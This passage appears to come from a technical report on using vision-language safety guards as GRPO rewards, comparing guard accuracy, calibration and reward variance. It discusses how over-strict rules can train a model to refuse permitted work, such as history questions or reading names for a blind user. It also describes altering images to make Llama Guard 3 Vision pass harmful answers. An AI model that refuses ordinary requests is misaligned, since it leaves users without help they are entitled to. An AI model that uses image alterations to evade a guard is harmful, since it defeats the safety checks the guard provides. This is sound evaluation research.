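Rong and colleagues used a gate to train a VLM, but their gate depends on a tag for the image and text combined. GPT-5 scored the safety of each image-text pair from 0 to 10. The researchers labelled pairs scoring 3 or lower unsafe and pairs scoring 7 or higher safe, and discarded pairs with a score in between or low confidence. The tags and the behaviour each count for half the reward, but the VLM gets no reward if its combined tag is wrong. An image guard could supply only the separate image tag, which is worth at most one eighth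 of the total reward.

The combined tag matters because a guard can rate an image correctly and still lead the gate to reward the wrong answer. LlavaGuard rates the photograph of the burning World Trade Center unsafe under its default policy. If a user asks what year the attack happened, a gate that rewards refusals for unsafe images would train the VLM to refuse a history question. The photo in the elevator example would probably cause the opposite mistake. LlavaGuard's disaster rule concerns people who died or were harmed, and the photo shows only flames and smoke. A guard that followed the rule would rate it safe, and the gate would reward plain directions to the elevator.

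### When rules become training goals

Llama Guard 3 Vision can rank a VLM's answers, but it ranks them by its own rules. Suppose the VLM writes four answers about the rash photo from the earlier example. One recommends the right treatment, one recommends the wrong treatment, one gives general information and suggests a doctor, and one declines. A guard that applied the specialised-advice rule (S6) perfectly would reward only the last two. The advantages would be −1, −1, +1 and +1, so GRPO would penalise recommending the right treatment as much as recommending the wrong one.

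The rule against identifying people has a similar effect. An answer that names the president in a photo of a speech earns 0, while one that describes only the podium and the crowd earns 1. The rule covers identification from any visual clue. Read literally, that includes the name on a footballer's shirt, so training could discourage a VLM from reading the name aloud to a blind user.

The effects of an overly strict rule are harder to undo in training than in a filter. A hospital that found S6 too strict could turn off that rule in its filter, and the answers it had blocked would reach users. But once training has made the VLM unlikely to write such answers, changing the guard's settings doesn't bring them back. The hospital would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy.

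Meta lets developers either describe the categories fully in the prompt or list only their titles, such as "S6: Specialized Advice". If the prompt gives only titles, the details of each rule have to come from the guard's training.

Developers who don't want to depend on edits to the category text can have the reward software treat an "unsafe" verdict as safe when S6 is the only code listed. This is riskier for privacy (S7), because the same code covers naming a famous singer and revealing a private person's home address. Ignoring it would remove the penalty for both.

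### Harms in the combination

Some requests are dangerous only with a particular image. He and colleagues test for this by crossing two images with two requests. In one example, the images show different parts of a lifting sling, a strap used to hoist loads, and only one shows a frayed section. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about a lesson in which the sling carries nothing. Their labels mark a risky combination with 1:

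| | Lifting a load | Lesson without a load |
|---|---|---|
| Frayed section in view | 1 | 0 |
| Another section in view | 0 | 0 |

The researchers subtract the second column from the first in each row, then subtract the lower result from the upper one. The result here is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, so changing the request matters more with one image than with the other. An image guard must give both cells in a row the same label, so its result is always zero. A classifier that reads only the request gives both cells in a column the same label, so the two differences cancel and the result is also zero. A classifier therefore needs both the image and the request to reproduce the pattern.

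A guard that receives both the image and the request can still miss risk that comes from their combination. JudiBench, a test set by He and colleagues, also measures how well models recognise this risk. Qwen3-VL-4B, the open VLM on which they built their guard, had an F1 of only 6%, averaged equally over the possible labels. Their training raised it to 53%.

Llama Guard 3 Vision also receives the image, the request and the answer, but it may not give the image enough weight. Chi and colleagues altered the images in harmful conversations to make the guard return "safe". Even with no limit on the alterations, the guard passed only 27% of the harmful answers, up from 6% with the original images. They conclude that it relies mainly on the text of the response. This helps it resist altered images, but it could easily lead the guard to reward an answer like "the elevator is at the end of the corridor",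 which is dangerous only because the image shows a fire.

The closest rule for that answer is the part of S6 that prohibits presenting something dangerous as safe. A developer who ignored S6 so that a VLM could answer medical questions would therefore also stop penalizing it for telling someone that a frayed sling is safe to use. Meta's longer prompt text for S6 mentions only financial, medical and legal advice, so it is unclear how well the guard enforces the rule about dangerous things when developers use that text.

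*ShieldGemma 2* excludes from its guard's scope harm that arises from the combination of a picture and the words printed on it. An image generator could produce a pleasant photo of a bridge with a caption urging the viewer to jump, and the guard might score it no worse than the same photo with a harmless caption. The limit also affects the guard's use as a gate. For example, Rong and colleagues' training set includes 300 text examples rendered as images, where any harm is in the words.

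ShieldGemma 2 is also not designed for conversations that mix text and images. If a user asks a generator for a portrait of a classmate and then, over several turns, for changes meant to humiliate the classmate, the guard receives only the latest picture. The harm may depend on who the person is and why the user wants the picture, but the guard computes the reward without that information.

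## How accurate are the guards in their makers' tests and in other people's?

In their makers' tests, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 catch about nine in ten unsafe images, and Llama Guard 3 Vision catches about nine in ten unsafe responses. The guards usually score much lower in other groups' tests. Part of the drop comes from differences in the task or the rules, and part comes from the guards' errors.

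### The makers' own tests

The table puts the makers' results in a common form. An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published figures.

| Guard and task | Unsafe share of test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses | 30%* | 91.6% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | 41%* | 62.3% | 5.2% | 73.3% |
| LlavaGuard-7B, images | 44%* | 91.4% | 9.7%* | 89.6%* |
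| ShieldGemma 2, sexual images | 39% | 89.7% | 8%* | 88.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2, dangerous images | 67% | 91.9% | 9%* | 93.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2, violent images | 32% | 90.4% | 10%* | 85.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 has a much higher F1 on danger than on violence, mostly because two-thirds of the images in the danger test are unsafe, compared with one-third in the violence test. If the violence test had the same mix, the guard's F1 on violence would be about 92%.

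Llama Guard 3 Vision has by far the lowest false positive rate, at 1.6% for responses, with a precision of 96.1%. Chi and colleagues measured this on an internal Meta test set, where OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 78.8% and a false positive rate of 24.3%. The comparison favours the guard in two ways. When GPT-4o refused to classify an item, they counted the refusal as an "unsafe" verdict. GPT-4o also received only the hazard list, while the guard was trained on tens of thousands of examples that followed Meta's labelling practices.

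The guard missed 38% of unsafe prompts, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of questions about images. Another of their results supports this explanation. In 100 harmful conversations with images, the guard missed 21% of the prompts and 6% of the responses. In 100 harmful text-only conversations, it missed 4% of the prompts and 16% of the responses.

Accuracy on responses also varies by hazard. F1 is 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons but 0.698 for child sexual exploitation, 0.764 for specialised advice and 0.797 for sex-related crimes. Nine of the 13 categories score below the overall F1 of 0.938, probably because the overall figure counts an "unsafe" verdict as correct even when the category code is wrong. The guard scores 0.967 on defamation and 0.957 on elections, although judging either can require facts that are not in the conversation. These scores may be high because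 the false claims in Meta's test are easy to recognise without checking them.

LlavaGuard-7B has a balanced accuracy of 90.84% on the 824 test samples that Helff and colleagues held back from training. The published percentages are consistent with the guard missing 31 of 360 unsafe samples and wrongly flagging 45 of 464 safe ones. The 360 unsafe samples come from only 90 images, each shown with four versions of the policy. If the guard tends to get all four versions of an image right or all four wrong, the margin of error on its recall is about six percentage points either way.

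The guard scored 93.9% on clear cases and 87.8% on borderline ones. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels keep its score on clear cases below 100%. The smaller LlavaGuard-0.5B came close to the 7B model, with a balanced accuracy of 88.7%.

LlavaGuard's makers also asked people to check its assessments of real and generated images from five other sources. The participants agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the written rationales. They may have agreed more often because they saw the guard's verdicts instead of labelling the images from scratch. The agreement rates also don't separate missed harm from false alarms.

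ShieldGemma 2's test has about 500 images per policy. All are synthetic and came from Google's image pipeline, as did part of the training data. *ShieldGemma 2* reports the guard's scores at the decision threshold that worked best for it. Using the guard's "Yes" or "No" answer instead lowers its F1 by 0.8%.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision outside Meta

When Helff and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 Vision on their own test set, it flagged two of the 360 unsafe samples (a recall of 0.56%) and none of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues measured a similarly low F1 of 0.48% on 3,295 images without any text, drawn from five collections, including UnsafeBench and two sets of hateful memes. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of zero on LlavaGuard's images.

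Most of these misses occur because Meta built the guard to judge messages, and a violent photograph with no message attached doesn't encourage anyone to commit a crime. But some look like errors even by Meta's rules. Meta's prompt text for sexual content covers depictions of nude adults. Of the 360 unsafe samples, 80 belong to LlavaGuard's nudity and sexual-content categories, and the guard flagged at most two of those 80.

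This test also shows a weakness in how Helff and colleagues score policy-following. They combine balanced accuracy with the share of policy exceptions that a guard gets right, and the right answer to every exception is "safe". Llama Guard 3 Vision got every exception right by calling almost everything safe, so its combined score was 66.9. ImageGuard caught 83% of the unsafe samples but rarely called an exception safe, so it scored only 27.0.

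Conversations are a fairer test for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Liu and colleagues tested it on SPA-VL-Eval, which has 3,282 questions about images, paired with a VLM's answers. The guard's F1 was 41% when classifying the answers, less than half of what Meta measured on its own set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM with no guard training, scored 60%. GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored 73%, but its training data included half of SPA-VL's training set.

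Images alone don't explain the low score, because Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 also ranged from 42% to 81% on five sets of text-only answers in the same study. The other Llama Guard models tended to do badly on the same sets. On BeaverTails, for example, four versions of Llama Guard scored between 65% and 72%, while BeaverDam, a guard trained on BeaverTails labels, scored 90%. This suggests that Meta and the creators of BeaverTails define harm differently. F1 alone can't show how much of the gap comes from that difference and how much from mistakes.

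Yu and colleagues tested the guards on BeaverTails-V, another set of questions about images with answers. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 67% on the answers and GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored 66%, although GuardReasoner-VL had led by 32 points on SPA-VL-Eval. The researchers' own guard, ProGuard-7B, scored highest at 83%, and its training data included BeaverTails-V. In both studies, the top-scoring guard had trained on data from the same source as the test.

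Some details of these tables are easy to misread:

- Liu and colleagues give text-only guards a score of zero on every image test and include those zeros in the overall averages. Their "ShieldGemma 2B" and "ShieldGemma 9B" are text-only models, so the zeros are not results for ShieldGemma 2.
- GuardReasoner-VL's advertised lead of 19 points over the runner-up is a lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which Liu and colleagues trained it.
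- The two papers seem to calculate F1 differently. For Llama Guard 3 Vision on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues report 58% and Yu and colleagues report 92%. Scores from one paper are therefore not comparable with scores from the other.

A developer who wants the reward to ignore some of Meta's categories, such as specialised advice, also needs the guard to name the right category. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving guards each test set's category list. Llama Guard 3 Vision named the right category for 3% of the unsafe items in BeaverTails-V, and its successor, Llama Guard 4, did so for 10%. The figures were 58% for ProGuard-7B and 63% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These lists differ from the one Llama Guard 3 Vision was trained on, so it may do better with Meta's own categories. But the results suggest that its category codes may be unreliable if a developer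 rewrites the list.

### LlavaGuard on Google's images

Google's test of LlavaGuard gives the best evidence on how much of a guard's drop in accuracy in other people's tests comes from different rules. Google ran the guard twice on the same images, first with LlavaGuard's own policy and prompt, then with Google's. It scored both runs against labels based on Google's rules. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of unsafe images.

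| Test | Guard and rules | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | LlavaGuard, own rules | 93.1% | 47.6% | 66% |
| | LlavaGuard, Google's rules | 98.9% | 67.2% | 31% |
| | ShieldGemma 2 | 89.7% | 87.6% | 8% |
| Danger | LlavaGuard, own rules | 100% | 67.0% | 100% |
| | LlavaGuard, Google's rules | 89.6% | 82.3% | 39% |
| | ShieldGemma 2 | 91.9% | 95.6% | 9% |
| Violence | LlavaGuard, own rules | 100% | 36.8% | 81% |
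| | LlavaGuard, Google's rules | 100% | 39.8% | 71% |
| | ShieldGemma 2 | 90.4% | 80.3% | 10% |

When run with its own policy, LlavaGuard flagged essentially every image in the danger test. Many of those verdicts may have been correct under that policy, which covers nine categories, while Google's danger labels cover only one kind of harm. For example, an image of illegal drug use violates LlavaGuard's policy even if it doesn't encourage anything dangerous.

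Giving LlavaGuard Google's rules removed about half of its false alarms on sexual images and about 60% of those on dangerous ones. These shares are a rough estimate of how many false alarms came from the difference in policy. The rest count as errors, because LlavaGuard raised them even when it had the rules that determined the labels.

On violent images, giving LlavaGuard Google's rules removed only about one false alarm in eight. LlavaGuard may have kept applying its own broader rule against violence, since it was trained to switch whole categories on and off but not to apply a new definition of violence. But GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model that never trained on LlavaGuard's rules, had almost the same result, with 100% recall and a false positive rate of about 70%. So at least part of the problem may be that Google's test labels separate gratuitous violence from other violence in a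 way that other models would not predict from the policy's text.

Google also tuned the decision threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and the untrained Gemma 3, but not for LlavaGuard or GPT-4o mini. A tuned threshold might have removed some of LlavaGuard's false alarms. It's unclear which of the two LlavaGuard 7B models Google tested.

A second test used 603 of the relabelled UnsafeBench images, both real and synthetic. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4% of the safe images in the violence test and 11% in the danger test. LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 60% and 31% with Google's rules, and 87% and 73% with its own. LlavaGuard therefore also raises false alarms on images that Google did not generate.

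ShieldGemma 2's F1 on sexual images was 64.2% on UnsafeBench, compared with 88.6% on Google's internal test. It still scored higher on UnsafeBench than LlavaGuard (42.1% with Google's rules), GPT-4o mini (57.1%) and Gemma 3 (50.4%). It also caught all of the dangerous images, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 caught 80%. However, very few images in that test were dangerous under Google's policy.

### Five policies for the same images

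Piao and colleagues created SafeEditBench to test whether guards follow rules they weren't trained on. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Google's image editor, Nano Banana, to make a safe version of each. The edits change as little as possible, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, so a guard can't rely on the general look of a scene.

People then labelled every image under five policies, L1 to L5, that Gemini had written. L1 is the most permissive, and none of the images break it. L5 is the strictest. It prohibits even a picture of a kiss, and 59% of the images break it. L3 and L4 are closest to ordinary social norms. The researchers report accuracy for L1, because F1 has no meaning when no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other four.

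| Model | L1 (accuracy) | L2 (F1) | L3 (F1) | L4 (F1) | L5 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49% | 17% | 32% | 66% | 65% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 45% | 6% | 14% | 37% | 51% |
| "Llama Guard" (no version given) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no guard training | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| GLM-4V-9B, no guard training | 0% | 15% | 28% | 68% | 73% |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on LlavaGuard's images | 44% | 20% | 35% | 70% | 65% |
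| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited images | 54% | 23% | 36% | 73% | 66% |

The L1 column is the easiest to interpret because L1 allows every image, which makes every flag a mistake. LlavaGuard-7B flagged 51% of the images and ShieldGemma 2 55%. About half of the images are unedited originals that break LlavaGuard's default policy, so a guard that applied that policy instead of L1 would also flag about half. Llama Guard correctly flagged nothing under L1, but it also missed every unsafe image under three of the other policies, so its perfect score doesn't show that it applied L1.

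LlavaGuard followed changed rules far better in its makers' test, where its published scores imply that it got 80 of 90 policy exceptions right. Those exceptions all use the "non-violating" wording from its training, whereas the L1 policy is ordinary prose with different headings. A developer who edits LlavaGuard's policy should therefore keep to the format used in its training and test any rule that doesn't fit it.

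The F1 scores for the other policies are misleadingly low under L2 and L3, where few images are unsafe, and misleadingly high under L5. A guard that flagged every image would have an F1 of 74% under L5, higher than any model in the table. GLM-4V-9B, a general VLM, flagged every image under L1, and its scores under the other policies are about what it would get by flagging every image there too. LlavaGuard-7B scores only two to four points higher than GLM-4V-9B under L2 and L3, and lower under L4 and L5.

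The researchers trained their own guard, SafeGuard-VL, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The version trained on LlavaGuard's images scored slightly lower than the untrained model under all five policies. Training on edited pairs raised the scores under L1, L2 and L4 but left the guard below the untrained model under L3 and L5. The benchmark is small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Piao and colleagues describe it both as 128 images and as 62 pairs, and the L1 scores are consistent with a total of 118 images.

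The stronger evidence for their method comes from comparing it with QwenGuard-7B, which the LlavaGuard team trained from the same base model on the same data by supervised training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B | SafeGuard-VL (GRPO only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's test set | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| General questions about images | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

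Supervised training scored higher than GRPO on LlavaGuard's own test, but it added only two points on UnsafeBench, where GRPO added 21. QwenGuard-7B also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photo, it returned a safety record instead of choosing one of the answers. A guard that fails to follow an unfamiliar instruction may also fail to apply an unfamiliar policy.

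In a longer version of the training, the model first learned to describe unsafe details in about 100,000 images and was then trained with GRPO. It scored 72.2% on UnsafeBench, compared with 47.3% for ShieldGemma 2. For this test, all models received OpenAI's content policy, which covers harms such as deception and spam that ShieldGemma 2 was never trained on. Its F1 was 72.9% for sexual content but 15.0% for self-harm.

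### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

The scores of LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer guards have overtaken them on several tests. Zhu and colleagues compared some of these in 2026. Their figures are average F1 scores on tests that involve images:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 76.1% | 63.4% |
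| Qwen3-Omni-30B, no guard training | 47.4% | 63.3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 70.6% |

GuardReasoner-Omni's lead on prompts is probably overstated, because four of the five collections used in the prompt tests (VLGuard, LlavaGuard, UnsafeBench and SPA-VL) also supplied its training data. The response scores matter more for training a VLM, and the gains there are smaller. GuardReasoner-Omni scores seven points higher than GuardReasoner-VL, which does no better than a general model without guard training.

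For images alone, Yu and colleagues found little difference between the best models. On LlavaGuard's images, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 75%, ProGuard-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 74%, and GuardReasoner-VL 7B had 70%. ProGuard did no better than the two general models, even though it had trained on other images from the LlavaGuard dataset. Both general models are now old, so these comparisons don't show how well the strongest general models of late 2026 would do as guards.

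*PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, adds a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, instead of running a separate guard. With Qwen3.5-9B as that model, it reached an average F1 of 74% on multimodal prompts, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 4. It slowed a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, by less than 2.4%, which would be attractive for a reward that has to score millions of outputs. However, PGuard's developers trained the classifier on a model with fixed weights, and reinforcement learning changes those weights and therefore the activations that the classifier reads. A developer would probably need to run PGuard on a frozen copy of the model, which would lose much of the computational advantage.

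## How much can a model learn from a safe-or-unsafe label?

A model learns most from a safe-or-unsafe label when about half of its rollouts for a prompt are unsafe, and almost nothing when nearly all of them are safe. If every label is correct and the reward is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, the model can learn through GRPO only from groups of rollouts that contain both labels, which become rare as training succeeds. Developers can replace the label with a finer score, but GRPO's normalisation can turn tiny differences in that score into full-size updates.

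### Groups with identical labels

As with an image-only score, identical labels make every advantage in a group zero. Suppose each rollout is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *G* rollouts in a group have the same label is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that they are all unsafe, and the second is the chance that they are all safe.

| Chance that a rollout is unsafe | Identical labels, *G* = 4 | *G* = 8 | *G* = 64 |
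|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | About 0% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | About 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 53% |

The formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. The model therefore learns as rarely from a prompt it answers harmfully 99% of the time as from one it answers harmfully 1% of the time, even though its behaviour most needs to change on the first.

Real training runs have more uniform groups than the average value of *p* suggests, because prompts differ in difficulty. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model started out solving about a quarter of the problems. If it had a 25% chance on every problem, 32% of groups of four would be uniform, but in one logged run 69% were.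 In a separate measurement with groups of two, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

Safety prompts could easily be just as uneven. If nine prompts in ten never get an unsafe answer and the tenth gets an unsafe answer half the time, 5% of answers are unsafe overall. But in 90% of groups of eight, all the answers would have the same label, compared with 66% if every prompt had the same 5% risk.

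The share of uniform groups also tends to grow during training. *SEVA* (2026) trained a model to check whether sources support a claim. At the start, about 37% of its outputs earned the reward. After 350 steps, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen to about 0.05, and the updates had almost stopped. For comparison, a group of eight answers with one unsafe answer has a standard deviation of 0.33.

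A group whose responses all get the same label can still change the model slightly. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward has no effect in such a group, but the penalty for drifting from the reference copy remains. The reference copy is usually the model from before training, so all-safe groups late in a safety run could pull the model slightly back towards its less safe starting point.

### What the label leaves out

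If one rollout in a group of eight is unsafe, the mean reward is 0.875 and the population standard deviation is 0.331, so the unsafe rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others gets about +0.38. Rong and colleagues use this group size and the population standard deviation. The contrast is greater when a larger group has only one unsafe rollout. In a group of 64, the unsafe rollout gets about −7.94 and each safe one gets about +0.13.

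These are strong updates based on very little information. A safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Each label carries an average of 0.29 bits when 5% of rollouts are unsafe, and 0.08 bits when 1% are.

The label omits how severe the harm is. An answer with a mildly demeaning joke and an answer with working instructions for a nerve agent both receive a reward of 0. If seven answers in a group contain such instructions and the eighth contains only the joke, all eight advantages are zero, so this reward doesn't teach the model to prefer the less harmful answer.

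The label also doesn't indicate which part of an output is harmful, so the penalty for one dangerous dose in an otherwise useful answer lowers the probability of every sentence in it. An image generator that draws a harmless street scene with one mutilated body in the corner gets the same 0 as one that fills the whole picture with gore. The model needs many comparisons between similar outputs to learn which part caused the penalty.

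Finally, a safe answer can be useless, as the refusals in the Qwen3Guard experiment were. When every answer in a group is labeled safe, the labels don't train the model to prefer an excellent explanation to a refusal.

### The guard's probability as a reward

Using the guard's probabilities is the least compute-intensive way to get a finer reward, because it needs no extra calls to the guard. ShieldGemma 2 already computes a score from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". A developer can do much the same with LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision by taking the probabilities of the safe and unsafe verdicts and dividing the first by their sum. Four answers that the guard labels safe might then receive rewards of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, which gives GRPO a ranking to train on.

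There is good evidence that a guard's probabilities contain information missing from its safe-or-unsafe label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a guard that directly computes the probability of harm from a request, an optional image and an answer. Its error rate was 17.2% overall, but 5.5% on the half of cases where it was most confident.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found a similar pattern in text guards. The smallest model in the first ShieldGemma family had an average F1 of only 35% at the usual threshold of 0.5. But its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones at every threshold, was 77%. The guard often ranked items correctly even when it put them on the wrong side of the threshold. Google reports an average area of 89% for ShieldGemma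 2 on Google's own images. However, these results measure ranking across different prompts or images, whereas GRPO needs a good ranking of several outputs for the same prompt.

A probability also doesn't measure severity. A guard may assign a 99% probability of "unsafe" to an image containing mild but prohibited nudity, and only 60% to a technical answer that helps someone build a bomb. If the reward is the probability of "safe", the image gets 0.01 and the bomb advice gets 0.40.

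Guards that reason before giving a verdict rarely assign it an intermediate probability. Na examined the probabilities that the 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL assigned to its verdicts, and 99.8% of them were practically 0 or 1. The guard's written reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the guard states it. Using these probabilities as a reward would be almost the same as using the label. LlavaGuard writes its rating before its rationale, so its probabilities may be more graded, but a developer would have to check.

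The choice of guard also affects how long scoring takes. On one graphics processor, GuardReasoner-VL 3B took about 10 seconds per verdict, while ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds, plus 0.09 seconds for an image. Scoring 2,560 answers one at a time, the number in Han's small run described earlier, would take about seven hours with GuardReasoner-VL 3B and seven minutes with ResponseGuard. ResponseGuard also had a slightly higher F1 on Na's test of responses, at 77.3% compared with 76.6%.

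Averaging many labels is another way to get a graded reward. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stops a language model after its first few tokens, samples 16 continuations, and estimates the risk of that opening as the share of continuations that a judge model rates unsafe. This estimate is graded even if the judge gives only binary verdicts, but it takes a lot of computation. Doing it at five points in each of eight rollouts would take 640 extra continuations per prompt. *ProbGuard* uses the estimates to train a guard that predicts the risk directly, which avoids the sampling once that guard is in use.

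### How reliable the probabilities are

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the verdicts that it gives with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Lek and colleagues measured it on seven text collections:

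| Guard | Average calibration error | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B, their own guard | 8.8% | 2% and 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, text-only | 9.5% | 2% and 27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, first generation | 11.9% | 3% and 21% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3% and 27% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3% and 27% |

Results differ more between collections than between guards. Both Llama Guards did worst on BeaverTails, perhaps because its definition of harm differs from Meta's.

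Calibration also depends on which model wrote the answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine text guards on answers from ten language models. Llama Guard 3, one of the nine, had a calibration error of 17% on answers from Qwen and 37% on answers from Koala. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so a guard that is well calibrated at the start of a run may not stay that way. In the same study, several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

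There is much less evidence about guards that read images. ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 4.3% in its developer's test. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a guard's probabilities with a single setting, reduced the error to 1.5%. None of these studies measured the calibration of LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision or ShieldGemma 2.

A well-calibrated guard can still give a useless reward. If 5% of answers to every prompt are unsafe, a guard that gives every answer a 5% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero. Poor calibration can also be harmless in GRPO. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe answers to safe and unsafe questions and asked guards to judge only the answers. With the unsafe questions, Llama Guard 3's average unsafe probability rose by 0.21 and Qwen3Guard's by 0.39. This makes the probabilities less accurate, but GRPO subtracts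 the group's mean reward, which cancels any increase shared by every answer to a question. A developer choosing a guard for its graded scores should therefore test how well it ranks several answers to the same prompt.

### Small differences, full-size updates

Suppose a VLM writes four harmless answers to a harmless question, and the guard's probabilities give them rewards of 0.991, 0.992, 0.990 and 0.993. The mean is 0.9915 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011. Dividing by such a small number produces large advantages:

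| Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
| 0.992 | +0.0005 | +0.45 |
| 0.990 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |
| 0.993 | +0.0015 | +1.34 |

If two of the answers had been clearly harmful, the advantages would have been about +1 and −1. The update is therefore about as strong for four harmless answers as for two harmless and two harmful ones. With a binary label, the four harmless answers would have caused no update. As unsafe answers become rare, more groups contain only harmless answers, and most updates may train the model to use harmless wording that the guard scores slightly higher.

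Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for a failure they saw in image generators. Their reward models scored picture quality and often gave similar pictures nearly identical scores. During training, the scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. Training with HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and training with UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images. These rewards measured quality instead of safety, but GRPO normalises a guard's scores in the same way.

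*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends filtering out prompts with little variation in reward, using reward models that discriminate better, or not dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the largest advantage in the table is 0.0015. A single clearly unsafe answer among eight would still get an advantage of −0.875, so real differences would dominate the training.

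However, the division can also prevent oversized updates. Kumar and colleagues, who train an image generator on a continuous similarity score, argue that rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones. Without normalisation, updates from the unsafe prompts could damage the model's ability to draw unrelated things.

A compromise is to increase δ, the small constant added to the standard deviation. Setting δ to 0.01 reduces the largest advantage in the table from 1.34 to 0.13, while the penalty for one clearly unsafe answer in eight changes only from −2.65 to −2.57. Rounding the rewards to one decimal place would also work here, because all four would become 1.0. But two nearly identical rewards on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 0.949 and 0.951, would differ by 0.1 after rounding.

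Wang and colleagues instead compare the images in pairs. A judge model picks the better image in each pair, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. This improved the generator's overall score on their benchmark by 5.8 percentage points. For eight images, this method takes at least 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

Pairwise comparison can also give equally safe images different rewards. A consistent judge that must always pick a winner would give four equally safe images win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same values as in the table. To avoid this, a safety judge would need to be able to declare a tie.

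### Finding more groups with both labels

Developers can also keep the binary label and try to get more mixed groups by making the groups larger. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, training with groups of four raised accuracy from 25.5% to 28.4%, while with groups of eight it reached 81.7% in the same number of steps.

Larger groups help less when unsafe answers are very rare. They waste fewer prompts, but they don't reduce the number of answers a developer needs to generate to find an unsafe one. At a 1% risk, that number averages 100 for any group size. Groups of eight produce one mixed group per 104 answers on average, and groups of 64 produce one per 135.

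Discarding uniform groups has a similar drawback. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways to discard them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples again to replace uniform groups. GRESO uses a prompt's past rewards to predict which groups will be uniform and skips them before generating any answers. Skipping saves computation, but a prompt that produced only safe answers early in training can produce unsafe ones later, so developers would have to recheck skipped prompts from time to time. They should also apply the filter to the total reward, because the model can still learn to be more helpful from an all-safe group if the reward measures helpfulness.

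Choosing harder prompts deals with the scarcity more directly. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that with binary rewards, GRPO's updates are strongest when half the rollouts succeed. If developers replace prompts with a 1% risk with prompts with a 20% risk, the share of mixed groups of eight rises from 8% to 83%. But they have to find or write those prompts, and replace them as the model improves. They also need to include harmless requests and reward the model for answering them, because training only on prompts that tend to elicit harmful responses does little to keep the model answering ordinary questions.

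Another option is to stop comparing rollouts with their group. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. This reached 73.8% accuracy with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. For safety, the main benefit is that the model would learn from prompts on which all its answers are harmful. But every answer in an all-safe group would get +1, including needless refusals. These updates mostly cancel out over many samples, but they add noise, especially late in a safety run, when most groups would be all safe.

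### Adding detail to the reward

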